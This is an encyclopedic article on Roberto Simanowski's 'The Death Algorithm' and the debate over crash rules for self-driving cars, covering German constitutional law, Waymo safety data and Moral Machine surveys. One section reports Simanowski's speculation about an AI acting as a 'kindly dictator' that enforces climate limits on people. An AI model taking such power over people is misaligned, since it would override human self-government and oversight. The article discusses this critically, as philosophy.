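# Roberto Simanowski's "The Death Algorithm and Other Digital Dilemmas"

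## The author, the book and its central claim

*The Death Algorithm and Other Digital Dilemmas* is a collection of seven essays by the German media scholar Roberto Simanowski. MIT Press published it in 2018 in an English translation by Jefferson Chase. The essays cover Facebook, smartphones, media education, Uber and self-driving cars. Simanowski worries throughout that societies have begun to treat political and ethical questions as technical problems that the right program will solve. The "death algorithm" of the title is his name for the rule a self-driving car would follow in an accident where someone is bound to die. Because software steers the car, somebody has to decide in advance who that will be.

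Simanowski, born in 1963, grew up in East Germany and studied German literature and history at the University of Jena. In the university's *Not as expected*, a short portrait in his own words, he recalls that he had counted on a quiet life "behind walls" as a literary critic. After the Berlin Wall fell, he went abroad on scholarships, went to Harvard as a postdoctoral researcher and stayed in the United States for ten years. He wrote his doctoral thesis on Goethe's brother-in-law and later his postdoctoral thesis on art on the internet. In 1999 he founded *dichtung-digital*, a journal for digital aesthetics in German and English, which he edited until 2014. From 2003 he held professorships at Brown University, the University of Basel and City University of Hong Kong, and since 2018, according to a press biography from si-kommunikation, he has lived as a freelance author in Berlin and Rio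 de Janeiro. He never got a chair in Germany, which he puts down to his lack of a network there, and he wonders whether his East German origins played a part. The jury of the German Non-Fiction Prize (Deutscher Sachbuchpreis) shortlisted his 2025 book on AI language models, *Sprachmaschinen* ("Language Machines"), for the 2026 award.

### The book and its German sources

Simanowski's early books dealt with digital art and literature. During the 2010s he turned to the political and ethical effects of digital media. The literary scholar Manuel Portela of the University of Coimbra describes this shift in a 2019 review (Portela, in *Ethicizing algorithms*). *Data Love*, *Facebook Society* and *The Death Algorithm* all belong to this later phase.

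It is a small paperback, 18 centimetres high, with 174 pages of essays after 31 pages of front matter and introduction. The cataloguers at Santa Clara University list *The Death Algorithm and Other Digital Dilemmas* (2018) as number 14 in the MIT Press series Untimely Meditations. The American publication date was 4 December 2018, according to Barnes & Noble's *The Death Algorithm and Other Digital Dilemmas*; British readers had to wait until 8 January 2019. After an introduction with the title "Coming Predicaments" the essays follow in this order:

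1. "Bullshit and Fast Food", on the manifesto that Mark Zuckerberg wrote for Facebook in 2017
2. "Smartphone Zombies", on people absorbed in their phones
3. "Marshmallow Culture", on instant gratification
4. "Traffic Cops and Media Education", on what schools should teach about digital technology
5. "Cannibalism and New Media", on digital art and what becomes of written text
6. "Uber-Drive", on the sharing economy
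7. "The Death Algorithm", on self-driving cars

Readers may find the essays listed under other titles. In the Technical University of Munich's entry for the e-book of *The Death Algorithm*, the opening essay has the subtitle "How Facebook used technology to create a world community", the fourth essay's title contrasts traffic cops with "detectives", and the third essay is called "New media: Pandora's gift". The third essay is almost certainly called "Marshmallow Culture" in the printed book, since John Gilbey, who teaches computer science at Aberystwyth University, uses that title in his review of the paperback for *Times Higher Education* (Gilbey (2019), in *The Death Algorithm and Other Digital Dilemmas, by Roberto Simanowski*). He also says the parts could largely stand alone, which fits what the catalogues show about the book's origin.

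Portela dates a German edition of the book to 2017, but neither the Santa Clara nor the Munich catalogue lists one. Both mark the text as a translation from German, but in place of a German title they give only "Essays. Selections", a standard heading for a selection of an author's shorter pieces. The heading doesn't prove that no German volume existed. Cataloguers also gave it to Simanowski's *Waste* (2018), the previous book in the series, and added a note naming the German original, *Abfall* (Berlin, 2017). The German publisher, Matthes & Seitz Berlin, gives the same title and year on its page for the translation, *Waste. A New Media Primer*. The records for *The Death Algorithm* have no note naming a German original.

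The most likely explanation is a mix-up between two books that appeared in the same series in the same year. Portela lists Simanowski's recent works with their German dates but omits *Waste*, so the year 2017 may have been attached to the wrong title. Unless a German volume from 2017 containing these seven essays turns up, it is safer to describe *The Death Algorithm* as an English selection from essays that Simanowski wrote in German.

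Simanowski's *Todesalgorithmus* (Passagen Verlag, Vienna, 2020) has nearly the same title as the English collection of 2018, but it is a different book. It has its own preface and is one continuous essay, which starts from the self-driving car and goes on to the climate crisis and the prospect of rule by machines. None of the other six essays of 2018 appears in its table of contents. The publisher marks it "Deutsche Erstausgabe" (first German edition), which does not prove that it is a new work, because German publishers also put those words on translations. It won the Tractatus prize for philosophical essay writing in 2020, according to the author's biography in the Deutscher Sachbuchpreis' *Sprachmaschinen*. The book is useful evidence of how Simanowski thinks about self-driving cars, but it should not be quoted as the text of the earlier collection.

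### What the introduction claims

The publisher's description at Penguin Random House presents the book's central claim as a question. Simanowski "wonders if" we are on the brink of a society that treats its social, political and ethical difficulties as technological ones that can be fixed by "the right algorithm, the best data, or the fastest computer". A technical answer to a social, political or ethical problem is usually called a technological fix. For example, a platform attempts one when it responds to bitter political argument among its users by adjusting the software that ranks their posts.

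Technological fixes are sometimes the right choice. Seat belts save lives without making anyone a better driver, and few people would rather have waited for drivers to improve. The complaint against such fixes has force only where people disagree about the goal. Better sensors can help a car detect more exactly who is standing in the road, but they can't settle whose safety should come first. A programmer who writes an answer into the code has taken a side in a moral dispute, whether or not anyone notices.

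In three passages from the introduction, which Portela quotes in his review, Simanowski turns this worry into something closer to a thesis. In the first, he writes that "Anything that can be measured will be measured", on the grounds of transparency, enlightenment and truth. Because these are ideals of the Enlightenment, a citizen who objects to being measured seems to be objecting to knowledge. Critics can't easily argue against a camera that recognises faces, or a score that ranks citizens, by calling it inaccurate, since its makers can always promise to improve the accuracy.

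Taken literally, the forecast is too strong. If nothing could stop a measurement, a law against collecting certain data would be pointless, yet Simanowski wants laws. Portela avoids this difficulty by reading the sentence to mean that, if measurement is coming anyway, society must define which uses of the results it will permit. On this reading, the introduction is compatible with a great deal of data collection. It might not satisfy someone who thinks the collection itself does the harm, because people who know they are being observed may behave differently even before anyone uses the data.

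Simanowski uses the phrase "regressive progress" for technical advance that no longer brings social advance. Portela starts from the scientific revolution of the seventeenth century, names social ranking and facial recognition as examples, and sees autonomy, privacy, liberty and self-determination at risk from systems that script what people do. "Regressive" is stronger than "disappointing", because a machine that fails to help only brings no progress, while a facial recognition system that works perfectly may leave people less free than a clumsy one would. In that case technical success increases the social loss, so improving the system further would not help.

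The phrase assumes that technology and society once advanced together, which is a generous view of the past given the child labour and long hours in early factories. The diagnosis of the present can still hold, since a given technology can make people worse off whatever earlier machines did. Simanowski has continued to use the idea. In *Fortschrittsfalle KI* ("The AI Progress Trap"), a later article for the political monthly *Blätter*, he argues that people who rely on AI as an aid think less actively and eventually lose some of their capacity for critical thought. The temptation to rely on an aid grows as the aid improves. He calls for media education that explains how the machines work, not for people to give them up.

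The book's remedy is the "ethicization of technology". According to the passage that Portela quotes, it "begins with the public in the domain of culture", where people negotiate their values and their ideas of what a civilisation should be. It aims at legal regulation, which Simanowski calls "an institutional guarantee of our normative preferences". So citizens first argue, in newspapers, novels, films and classrooms as well as in parliaments, about what they want a technology to respect. Legislators then turn the outcome into rules that bind companies, including those that wanted a different outcome.

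Simanowski is not rejecting technology here. He would not need a public debate about how to program self-driving cars if he wanted to keep them off the road. In his later book, *Todesalgorithmus* (2020), he expects such cars to reduce accidents, travel costs and energy use, and writes that it would be morally irresponsible not to introduce them. This cannot prove what he thought two years earlier, but it is consistent with the introduction's proposal to regulate technology by law, which assumes that technology will remain in use.

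The programme does not leave ethics to engineers either. Companies can employ philosophers, and according to Penguin Random House's description, the book explains why philosophy may become the most important element in the car and technology industries. But even a thoughtful engineer or company ethicist has no mandate to decide for everyone else, and a company can drop its own code of conduct when the code becomes expensive. Portela connects this point to Martin Heidegger's idea that the essence of technology is nothing technological. If the important effects of a digital system are changes in law, work and public life, expertise in building the system does not qualify someone to judge it.

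This remedy is difficult because it relies on "our normative preferences", and publics disagree, both between countries and within them. A majority might also prefer a rule that a constitution forbids. German law, for example, has a principle called the Aufrechnungsverbot, which forbids weighing human lives against one another, by number or by kind. Suppose that a public debate ended in broad support for cars that always spare the larger group. Ethicization as a procedure would seem to require a law to that effect, but the Aufrechnungsverbot would rule it out. Simanowski's appeal to public negotiation in the introduction can therefore conflict with his appeal, when he writes about self-driving cars, to a principle that is supposed to hold whatever the public prefers.

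### Three ideas from moral philosophy

The dispute over the death algorithm draws on two old theories of right and wrong. Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one with the best total outcome, for example the fewest deaths. Everyone's welfare counts equally and is added into one sum, so a utilitarian can hold that it is right, even obligatory, to let one person die to save five. The theory suits programmers because a computer can calculate the sum once somebody has supplied the values.

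In duty-based ethics, which philosophers associate with Immanuel Kant, some acts are wrong whatever good they bring about. Kant held that every person has a dignity that cannot be traded against other goods, and that nobody may use another person merely as a means to an end. Someone who takes this view can agree that five deaths are worse than one and still refuse to kill one person to save five.

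The trolley problem is the standard test of where the two theories disagree. A runaway tram will kill several people unless someone diverts it to another track, where it will kill one. The British philosopher Philippa Foot introduced an early version in 1967. Many people would divert the tram but would be unwilling to push a man off a bridge to stop it, although the same number would die, and philosophers have argued ever since about what makes the difference. The problem has become the usual way to discuss self-driving car accidents because the situations are similar. But the person at the switch decides on the spot about people they can see, while a programmer decides long in advance, about strangers, and for every car that runs the software.

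## The argument of the title essay

The death algorithm applies only in a dilemma, an accident in which every option the car has kills or badly injures someone. In Penguin Random House's description of the 2018 book, the car can hit a group of pedestrians, a mother and child, or a brick wall. Such cases are exceptional. In *Tod durch Algorithmus?* (2019), Antje von Ungern-Sternberg, a law professor at Trier, points out that crash software mostly has to prevent or limit damage and injuries, and that it works with probabilities, whereas the thought experiments assume that deaths are certain.

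Simanowski sets out his reasoning most clearly in the opening pages of *Todesalgorithmus* (2020), where he calls the death algorithm the younger brother of SpamAssassin, an early filter for junk e-mail. The filter learned to recognise patterns and sort messages, at first under supervision and later without it. A car's software sorts what lies ahead in much the same way, but its mistakes may be impossible to undo, whereas a user can retrieve a misfiled e-mail.

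### Five premises and a conclusion

In numbered form, the argument runs as follows:

1. Self-driving cars will cut accidents, so it would be wrong not to introduce them.
2. Some accidents will still leave only a choice of victims.
3. A human driver reacts on the spot, but a car must follow a rule that somebody has fixed beforehand.
4. Any such rule sets lives against one another.
5. The ban on weighing lives, the Aufrechnungsverbot, forbids that.

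The conclusion is that the technology makes a society program what its own principles rule out.

Without premise 1, the argument would simply be a case for keeping the cars off the road. Simanowski rules out that option because, he writes, the on-board computer has the driving experience of all the other computers, processes far more information than a person can, and never gets tired, drives drunk or texts at the wheel. Refusing such cars would therefore mean accepting preventable deaths, but a society that allows them has to write the forbidden rule.

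Premise 2 is compatible with any level of safety short of perfection. Simanowski writes that deaths in the remaining accidents can only be chosen ("wählbar"), not avoided.

Premise 3 depends on the difference between excusing an act afterwards and permitting it in advance. Von Ungern-Sternberg illustrates the German debate with a case similar to the trolley problem, which the criminal lawyer Hans Welzel published in 1951. A runaway goods wagon is about to hit a crowded passenger train, and a railwayman diverts it onto a siding, where it kills three workers. Welzel wanted the law to excuse the railwayman, so that his act would remain wrong but he would not be punished. Welzel's real concern was doctors who had taken part in the Nazi "euthanasia" programme and who claimed after the war that they had given up some patients to save many others. German lawyers have broadly accepted this kind of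 excuse, but most would probably deny it to the railwayman, because the workers were not in danger until he diverted the wagon.

This kind of excuse is meant for people under pressure. The programmer, as von Ungern-Sternberg also observes, has months to think and is in no danger, so a rule in the code looks more like permission to kill than a panicked turn of the wheel. This is the best reason to think self-driving cars raise a problem that human drivers do not.

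The argument depends most on premise 4, because of the word "any". In the 2020 preface, Simanowski imagines the car swerving to avoid either a child or some pensioners, and he writes that either decision breaks the ban. That is plausible for a rule that compares people by age or counts them. A car that drew lots, or always braked in its own lane, would also determine who dies, but without comparing anyone. The conclusion follows in full only if premise 4 also covers those rules.

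### The ruling on hijacked airliners

The legal basis for premise 5 is human dignity, which Article 1 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, declares inviolable. Article 2 protects the right to life, which parliament may limit by statute as long as the statute does not violate dignity.

In its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied these articles to the killing of a few to save many. The German parliament had passed an Aviation Security Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a 2003 incident in which an armed man threatened to crash a small aircraft into the European Central Bank's tower in Frankfurt. The act allowed the armed forces, on the defence minister's order, to shoot down an aircraft that someone meant to use against human lives, if nothing else could avert the danger. Six frequent air travellers challenged this provision, and the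 court declared it void.

The judges began from the principle that the state may not turn a person into a mere object. Passengers in a hijacked plane can neither influence what happens nor escape it. If the state shoots them down, it treats them as things, just as the hijackers do, because it uses their deaths "as a means to save others" and denies them the value that every human being has. The judges added that a minister would usually have to act on suspicion, since people on the ground can hardly know what is going on in the cabin.

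The court then turned to the opposing arguments. Some lawyers had suggested that anyone who boards a plane consents to this risk, which the judges called "an entirely preposterous fiction". Others had argued that the passengers were doomed anyway. The court replied that life and dignity deserve the same protection however long a person has left, and that nobody could reliably know that the passengers were beyond rescue. It also refused to regard the passengers as part of the weapon. It left open whether citizens might ever have to give their lives to save the state itself from destruction, since the Act dealt with lesser dangers. Finally, the court held that the state has a duty to protect the people on the ground, but only by means that the constitution allows.

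The ban on weighing lives follows almost directly from this. If saving a full stadium cannot justify killing the passengers of one plane, then saving a larger number of people cannot justify killing innocent people. The point about remaining lifetime also rules out ranking lives by age.

The Federal Constitutional Court held that shooting down a plane with only attackers on board would not violate their dignity, because holding people responsible for what they have freely chosen to do treats them as persons. (The court still struck down the whole provision because the federal parliament also lacked the power to enact it, but that ground has no bearing on cars.) This reasoning matters for premise 4, because responsibility for the danger is a reason to choose one victim over another that does not measure what anyone's life is worth. Von Ungern-Sternberg accordingly accepts a rule that puts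 the risk on a pedestrian who crosses at a red light, though she wonders whether a car could detect such breaches well enough.

The ruling concerned soldiers acting under a statute, whereas private companies build cars. German lawyers apply its reasoning to companies through the doctrine that human dignity also has legal effects between private parties. Von Ungern-Sternberg therefore regards a manufacturer's ranking of people by personal characteristics as unlawful even if no public authority ordered it.

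### One accident under three rules

The publisher's example shows how much depends on the rule. Suppose the group consists of four pensioners, the mother is thirty, her child is five, and the car carries one passenger, aged forty. Anyone the car hits will die, and if it hits the wall, the passenger will die.

A rule that minimizes deaths sends the car into the wall and kills its one passenger. On Simanowski's premises, this is the clearest case of the forbidden weighing of lives by number, because the passenger dies for being outnumbered two or four to one. Like the people in the hijacked plane, the passenger can do nothing about the decision.

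Von Ungern-Sternberg nevertheless considers this rule compatible with dignity. She argues that the Aviation Security Act authorised a direct attack on particular people, while a crash rule distributes the risks of driving in advance, and chance determines who ends up in the smaller group. The disagreement depends on when one judges the rule. Before anyone sets out, the rule lowers everybody's risk of dying in traffic, but a second before the crash, following it kills a particular person who would otherwise have survived.

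If the rule protects the passenger, the car can't steer into the wall, but it still has to choose between the two groups on the road. If its second criterion is to minimize deaths, it kills the mother and child. The software thus weighs lives by kind, since those inside the car count for more than those outside. Many buyers might want that. Gilbey asks in his review whether you would buy a car that gave an unknown pedestrian a better chance of survival than your family.

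A defender of this rule can argue that the law obliges nobody to sacrifice themselves, and German criminal law may excuse a driver who kills to survive. Von Ungern-Sternberg answers that the passenger of a self-driving car is no longer a driver and, like someone on a train, has handed over both the steering and any emergency decisions. The excuse therefore does not apply, and the equal right to life decides the matter.

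A rule that gives priority to the youngest protects the child, and therefore the mother beside it. It also puts the passenger ahead of the pensioners, so the car drives into the group and four people die. This rule conflicts most with German law, which, according to Simanowski, does not allow a lesser evil to be identified on grounds such as age, gender or cultural values. Von Ungern-Sternberg compares the right to life with the right to vote. An eighteen-year-old will live with the results of an election far longer than an eighty-eight-year-old, yet each has one vote.

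Age can still affect the calculation indirectly. According to figures she quotes, a driver of seventy is three times as likely to die in a crash as a driver of twenty. She would let the software use such statistics to predict injuries, but not to value lives. A car programmed only to minimize deaths would then often steer away from the old and towards the young, because the young are more likely to survive.

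### An ethic of numbers

Simanowski's criticism extends beyond the conflict between a machine and a legal principle. Portela reports that the 2018 essay treats the death algorithm as a symptom of a dominant "utilitarian social engineering logic", which calculates the value of human life against established legal and ethical principles.

Marques and Portela asked Simanowski about the book's title in a July 2020 e-mail interview, *How much can one argue within a couple of seconds?* He said that the mathematical logic of algorithms "incites an ethic that is based on numbers", whether the number of people rescued or the number of years they still have to live. In his view, this pushes society from the duty-based ethics of the German constitution towards utilitarianism.

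This goes too far as a claim about computers. A car can follow the instruction "brake and stay in lane" as easily as it can count people, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer counting. A weaker version is more convincing. Once a car's sensors can tell four people from one, ignoring the difference is also a decision, and the manufacturer would have to defend it to the families if the four were killed.

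His main evidence for the shift is Ferdinand von Schirach's courtroom drama *Terror*. In the play, a German military officer shoots down a hijacked airliner on his own authority, killing the 164 people on board to save 70,000 in a Munich stadium. The audience votes on the officer's guilt, and audiences in Germany and elsewhere have generally acquitted him. Simanowski finds these acquittals at odds with the German constitution.

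The conflict is less clear than Simanowski suggests. In 2006 the constitutional court decided only that the legislature may not authorise such a shot in advance, and it expressly left open how criminal law should treat someone who gives the order anyway. A spectator who votes to acquit may think that the officer did right because he saved more lives than he took. Another may think that he did wrong, but in a situation where few people would have the heart to punish him. This second view is closer to Welzel's and is consistent with the court's ruling.

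Simanowski also objects to the voting itself. When the public decides such a question, he told Marques and Portela, the majority wins rather than the best argument. He says the same of the Moral Machine, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology website that asks visitors who should die in a series of car accidents. This eases the conflict between his trust in public negotiation and his defence of a fixed principle, since by negotiation he evidently means an exchange of reasons rather than a poll. But parliaments also decide by majority after debating the reasons.

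He returned to the subject in a chapter of *Transformative Technologien*, a law volume edited by Fateh-Moghadam and Zech (2021). The chapter's title describes the principle that dignity cannot be weighed as a victim of artificial intelligence. Fateh-Moghadam and Zech use "transformative" for technologies that can change the values by which people judge them. Applied to the death algorithm, this idea makes the conclusion more troubling. A society can break its own principle and still hold it, but after decades of living with cars that count victims, it may no longer see what the objection was.

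### From the car to government by AI

In *Todesalgorithmus*, Simanowski calls the death algorithm the test drive for a society in which AI takes the wheel. He blames the climate crisis on earlier technical progress and argues that people put themselves and the present before others and the future, a weakness that democracy doubles. He asks whether a strong enough AI, acting on a human mandate, could ensure human survival where people cannot. He imagines this AI as a worried nanny or a kindly dictator, and concedes that neither technology nor politics is ready for it.

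Such a handover would also relieve people of having to choose and of the risk of choosing wrongly. Simanowski describes this as the biblical story in reverse. Humanity left paradise when it reached for the knowledge of good and evil, and it would return by letting machines make its decisions, as apps already do when they plan a route or suggest a partner. He writes that whether this would be desirable depends on what one thinks the meaning of life is and how much autonomy is part of it.

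The book ends with Hegel's world spirit, the idea that reason realises itself in history through people who pursue their own aims without seeing the larger result. Simanowski casts the inventors of Silicon Valley as the spirit's managing directors. On this view, engineers who only wanted to sell a safer car would help bring about a transfer of power that none of them planned.

The book won the Tractatus prize, which is worth 25,000 euros and is awarded by the Austrian philosophy symposium Philosophicum Lech. In the symposium's press release, *PM Preisträger des Tractatus 2020* (2020), the juror Thomas Vašek praises Simanowski for avoiding both uncritical enthusiasm for technology and apocalyptic pessimism. An author's note in the art magazine *springerin* later mistakenly credited the prize to the English collection of 2018.

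Simanowski's article *How We Are Saving the World with Digital Technology* (2021) takes the idea of the kindly dictator further. He writes that the climate crisis is mainly a problem of willpower, because people know what they should do but fail to do it. He compares giving AI a mandate to setting an alarm clock, since in both cases people agree today to something that will hurt tomorrow. The AI would track who had used up their allowance of air miles and beef, and it would enforce the limit. He calls the problem of installing such a ruler democratically "the political squaring of the circle".

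The car is a poor test case for the climate AI. Its software would have to make a choice that, on Simanowski's account, nobody may make, while the climate AI would enforce a choice that people had already made but could not keep to. Both cases do subordinate the individual to a total. In the 2021 article, Simanowski discusses a law that Isaac Asimov added to his fictional rules for robots, which requires a machine to protect humanity as a whole, and notes that it gives the machine a licence to kill individuals.

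Simanowski defends the one person whom a self-driving car would sacrifice to save several. When the survival of the species is at stake, however, he writes with some sympathy about individuals who accept their subordination to it. He warns that the 2020 book is speculation, meant more to be heard than to be right, but he doesn't explain why dignity should bind the programmer of a car more strictly than the programmer of a government.

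## Objections to the argument and what the law decided

### Are the cars safer?

Simanowski's first premise is that self-driving cars will cut accidents, so it would be wrong not to introduce them. The drop in accidents was a forecast when he published the book, but researchers can now check it against several years of driverless traffic, though most of the evidence comes from Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project and runs driverless taxis in American cities.

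*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), published in July 2026, is the newest independent comparison of crash rates. It used the crash reports that operators of self-driving cars had to file with the American road safety agency between 2021 and 2024. A raw count would have made the cars look worse than they were, because the companies had to report even a scraped underbody, whereas people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the crash accounts and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Only 22 per cent of 736 crashes met this standard.

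Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers in the same cities, which makes Waymo's rate 68 per cent lower. The rate of crashes with injuries was 81 per cent lower. The results varied by city, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, where the study's authors work. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers. Other operators don't publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate a rate for them. A newer study, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), covers every operator, but it compares the types of crash and not their frequency.

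Waymo's own figures, which cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, show 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped beforehand. Deaths alone are also too rare for a firm comparison. American traffic kills a little over one person per 100 million miles, so the average rate would mean only about three deaths over Waymo's whole distance.

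Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, warns that a system could reduce crashes overall while shifting the danger from people inside the car to people outside it. Waymo's figures show no such shift. Its cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected under the human benchmark.

Simanowski's reasons for the premise, that a computer processes more information and never tires or drinks, are weaker. *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes*, a 2020 IIHS study, estimated that these advantages alone would prevent about a third of crashes. Preventing the rest would require programming the cars to put safety first. If that is right, much of the gain depends on how cautiously companies choose to make their cars drive, and that choice affects every journey, including the great majority without a dilemma.

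### Cars that estimate risks

The second premise is that some accidents leave only a choice of victims, and the third is that a car must follow a rule set in advance. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair accept both in their book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2025). They write that "we the people have to decide who to save and who to kill". Much of the book is a dialogue between two invented professors. Principia trusts law and moral theory and distrusts surveys, while Skeptico thinks the moral views of ordinary people deserve consideration.

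Jan Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz and is writing a doctorate in Hamburg, adds an engineer called Technico. Technico objects that a real car never faces the choice as philosophers describe it. Current systems can't reliably recognise age, gender or social status, and they sometimes miscount the people in front of them. They also can't predict with certainty what a manoeuvre will do. If a car swerves, other road users may react unpredictably, and if it leaves the road, it may lose its grip, roll over or hit something its sensors missed. The software compares estimates of harm, all of which may be wrong.

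Paulo and Kirchmair reply that a thought experiment is supposed to leave such things out. They call the trolley problem a "laboratory of the mind", in which philosophers isolate one moral question by holding everything else fixed. Hölzer accepts this defence for philosophy but not for a book that includes advice for lawmakers. He notes that regulators are told in the last chapter that "probabilities matter", although probabilities are set aside in an earlier chapter.

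The engineering objection does show that it is unrealistic to imagine a car inspecting a mother, a child and four pensioners and choosing whom to kill. But the ethical problem returns when a car spreads risk among road users. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road. If the car brakes in its lane, the pedestrian has a 10 per cent chance of dying. If it swerves, the pedestrian is safe, but a cyclist who was in no danger now has a 2 per cent chance of dying. A programmer who sets the car to minimize expected deaths can predict that, across a thousand such cases, swerving will kill about twenty cyclists and save about a hundred pedestrians.

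It still matters that the deaths are uncertain. Every licensed driver imposes small risks on strangers, and nobody thinks this treats those strangers as mere objects. Hölzer does not settle the hard question of how much risk a car may transfer to someone who did nothing to cause the danger, or how to compare injuries of different severity.

Hölzer notes that sensors detect small people less easily than large ones, so a car may endanger children more than adults although nobody intended it. A company can reduce such gaps by labelling groups of people in its training data and testing how well the car detects each group. Equal protection may therefore require software that distinguishes between people, even if it must not rank them.

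None of this removes the need for a rule made in advance, since "always brake" is also such a rule. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a fourteen-member panel appointed by the transport minister and chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, gives a further reason to find deciding in advance troubling. It describes a car on a hillside road that detects children playing ahead. A human driver could choose to go over the cliff and die in their place. If the software steers the car over the cliff, that may be the right choice, but somebody else has decided that the driver should die. The commission regards this as a loss of self-determination, which fits Simanowski's worry about handing moral decisions to machines.

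### Staying in lane and drawing lots

Premise 4, that any rule sets lives against one another, is the weakest part of the argument. Hölzer wants cars to brake by default, and a car that always brakes in its own lane needs no information about who or how many people are in front of it.

A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping systems, R157, already comes close to this. As Hölzer reports, it allows a car to evade a collision only if the manoeuvre is at least as safe as braking for the people inside and outside, does not cause a collision with another road user in the car's predicted path, and does not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard. A car may therefore swerve into an empty space but not into a bystander. Engineers still have to decide what risk of hitting the bystander is acceptable. The regulation covers cars whose driver must be ready to take over,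 but Hölzer argues that this makes little difference in the last second before a crash, when no human could take over in time.

He has some support in moral philosophy. Paulo and Kirchmair think that a car may swerve to save a larger group but may not use a person as an obstacle. In their example, an empty car with failed brakes is heading for five pedestrians, and a tiny car with one passenger could be steered into its path to stop it. They think steering the tiny car there would be wrong, but concede that no explanation of how this differs from swerving has convinced many philosophers. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who named the trolley problem, eventually changed her mind and rejected diverting the trolley too. Hölzer concludes that an intuition nobody can explain is a poor basis for software.

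A lottery also avoids comparing people, but it is a worse rule. Suppose a car must hit either five people or one, and the five are in its lane half of the time. Both a coin toss and staying in lane then kill three people on average, while minimizing deaths kills one. The coin toss is worse because, half of the time, it sends the car towards people who were in no danger. Its advantage is that everybody gets the same chance of surviving, wherever they are standing. One could weight the lottery in favour of the larger group, but the software would then have to count people again.

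Simanowski could answer that a state which chooses the braking rule, knowing that two more people will die in each accident of this kind, has also decided whose lives to save. It has, but the ban on weighing lives prohibits sacrificing some people for others, not every decision with foreseeable deaths. The 2006 ruling on hijacked airliners made the same distinction.

A society can keep its principle if it accepts more deaths in these rare accidents, so the title essay has not shown that the technology makes a society program what its principles rule out. That position is still uncomfortable, since a statistician could estimate how many people die each year because of the principle. Hölzer's technical case for braking will also weaken as cars get better at predicting the results of a swerve. If they become good enough, anyone who still wants them to stay in their lane will have to defend the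 rule on moral grounds alone.

### Agreeing before the accident

Premise 5 is that the ban on weighing lives forbids these rules. Von Ungern-Sternberg replied that a crash rule only distributes risk, before anyone knows who the victim will be. Hevelke (2016), in *Selbstfahrende Autos und Trolley-Probleme*, had already examined software that weighs potential victims against one another to minimize the number and severity of injuries. He discussed whether such weighing turns the victims into instruments, whether it raises the risk for particular groups, and whether it is fair.

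According to the ethics commission, which lists this work among its sources, the argument holds only if the rule lowers the risk to every road user equally. In that case, the rule was also in the interest of the person it later kills. The commission compares this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand but protects everybody from infection.

The condition that every road user must gain equally is hard to meet, because people's habits differ. In accidents with five people on one side and one on the other, anybody involved has a one-in-two chance of dying if the car stays in lane. If the car minimizes deaths, only the person on their own dies, and the average chance falls to one in six. But for somebody who cycles or walks alone, and would be the single person in three out of four such accidents, the risk rises to three in four. Even solitary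 cyclists are probably safer among self-driving cars than among human drivers, but cars that always brake in lane would give them the same benefit without the extra risk.

People who start from dignity also deny that a reasonable bargain amounts to consent. The Federal Constitutional Court refused to infer consent from boarding a plane, and few pedestrians have agreed to such a bargain by crossing a road. The comparison with vaccination is also imperfect, because a doctor who gives an injection expects the patient to benefit and does not know that this patient will be harmed, whereas the victim of a crash is already known at the moment it happens.

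This reply is strongest when death is certain. If a car only shifts small probabilities, as engineers expect, the case looks more like vaccination, and it is harder to say that the car has used anyone as a means. Critics of premise 5 can therefore use Hölzer's point about uncertainty, although he argues from it for braking.

The commission did not resolve the conflict. It thought that programming cars to minimize victims could be compatible with human dignity, but refused to conclude from this that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It allowed that the answer might differ when several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many can be saved. Its members could not agree on this point and asked for more research.

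### What surveys can settle

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, published in 2016 by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, reports six online surveys of about 1,900 Americans on how self-driving cars should behave. In the first survey, 76 per cent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants were much less keen to own such a car. Asked how likely they were to buy a self-driving car, on a scale from 0 to 100, they gave a median answer of 59 if the government did not regulate this choice and 21 if it required cars to minimize deaths. The researchers warned that such a law could lead to more deaths by delaying the adoption of a safer technology.

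The Moral Machine survey of 2018 was far larger. Edmond Awad and colleagues, including the three researchers who wrote the earlier study, used the website that Simanowski criticises to collect 40 million choices between two outcomes, in ten languages and from 233 countries and territories. Visitors most strongly preferred to save humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The strength of these preferences varied between three broad groups of countries. Too few people in Africa took part for the researchers to identify a separate African group.

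The website did not let visitors choose to treat everyone equally. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added that option in a study with fewer than 1,000 participants. Hölzer reports that the share who wanted to save people of high social status then fell from 79.7 to 12.7 per cent, and that 61.1 per cent wanted the car to treat all ages equally. Paulo and Kirchmair write that 81.6 per cent still preferred to save the larger number, and they treat this as perhaps their book's most important finding. Hölzer thinks they have reversed the figures. He reads the study's supplementary data as showing that 81.6 per cent chose equal treatment and only 17.9 per cent wanted to save more lives.

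Better surveys would remove some of these defects, but they still could not establish what is permissible, because they record what people think is right, and people can be wrong. If a large and careful survey found that most people wanted cars to spare the rich, that would be no reason to allow such cars. Constitutional rights exist partly to protect individuals from the majority. The 2016 study adds a practical difficulty, since the same person may approve of a rule but avoid buying a car that follows it, and the results don't show which attitude lawmakers should follow.

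Some critics doubt whether the question deserves so much attention. In Science Media Center's *Welcher Ethik sollten autonome Autos folgen?*, a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology was glad that the Moral Machine authors themselves acknowledged that trolley problems have no special importance.

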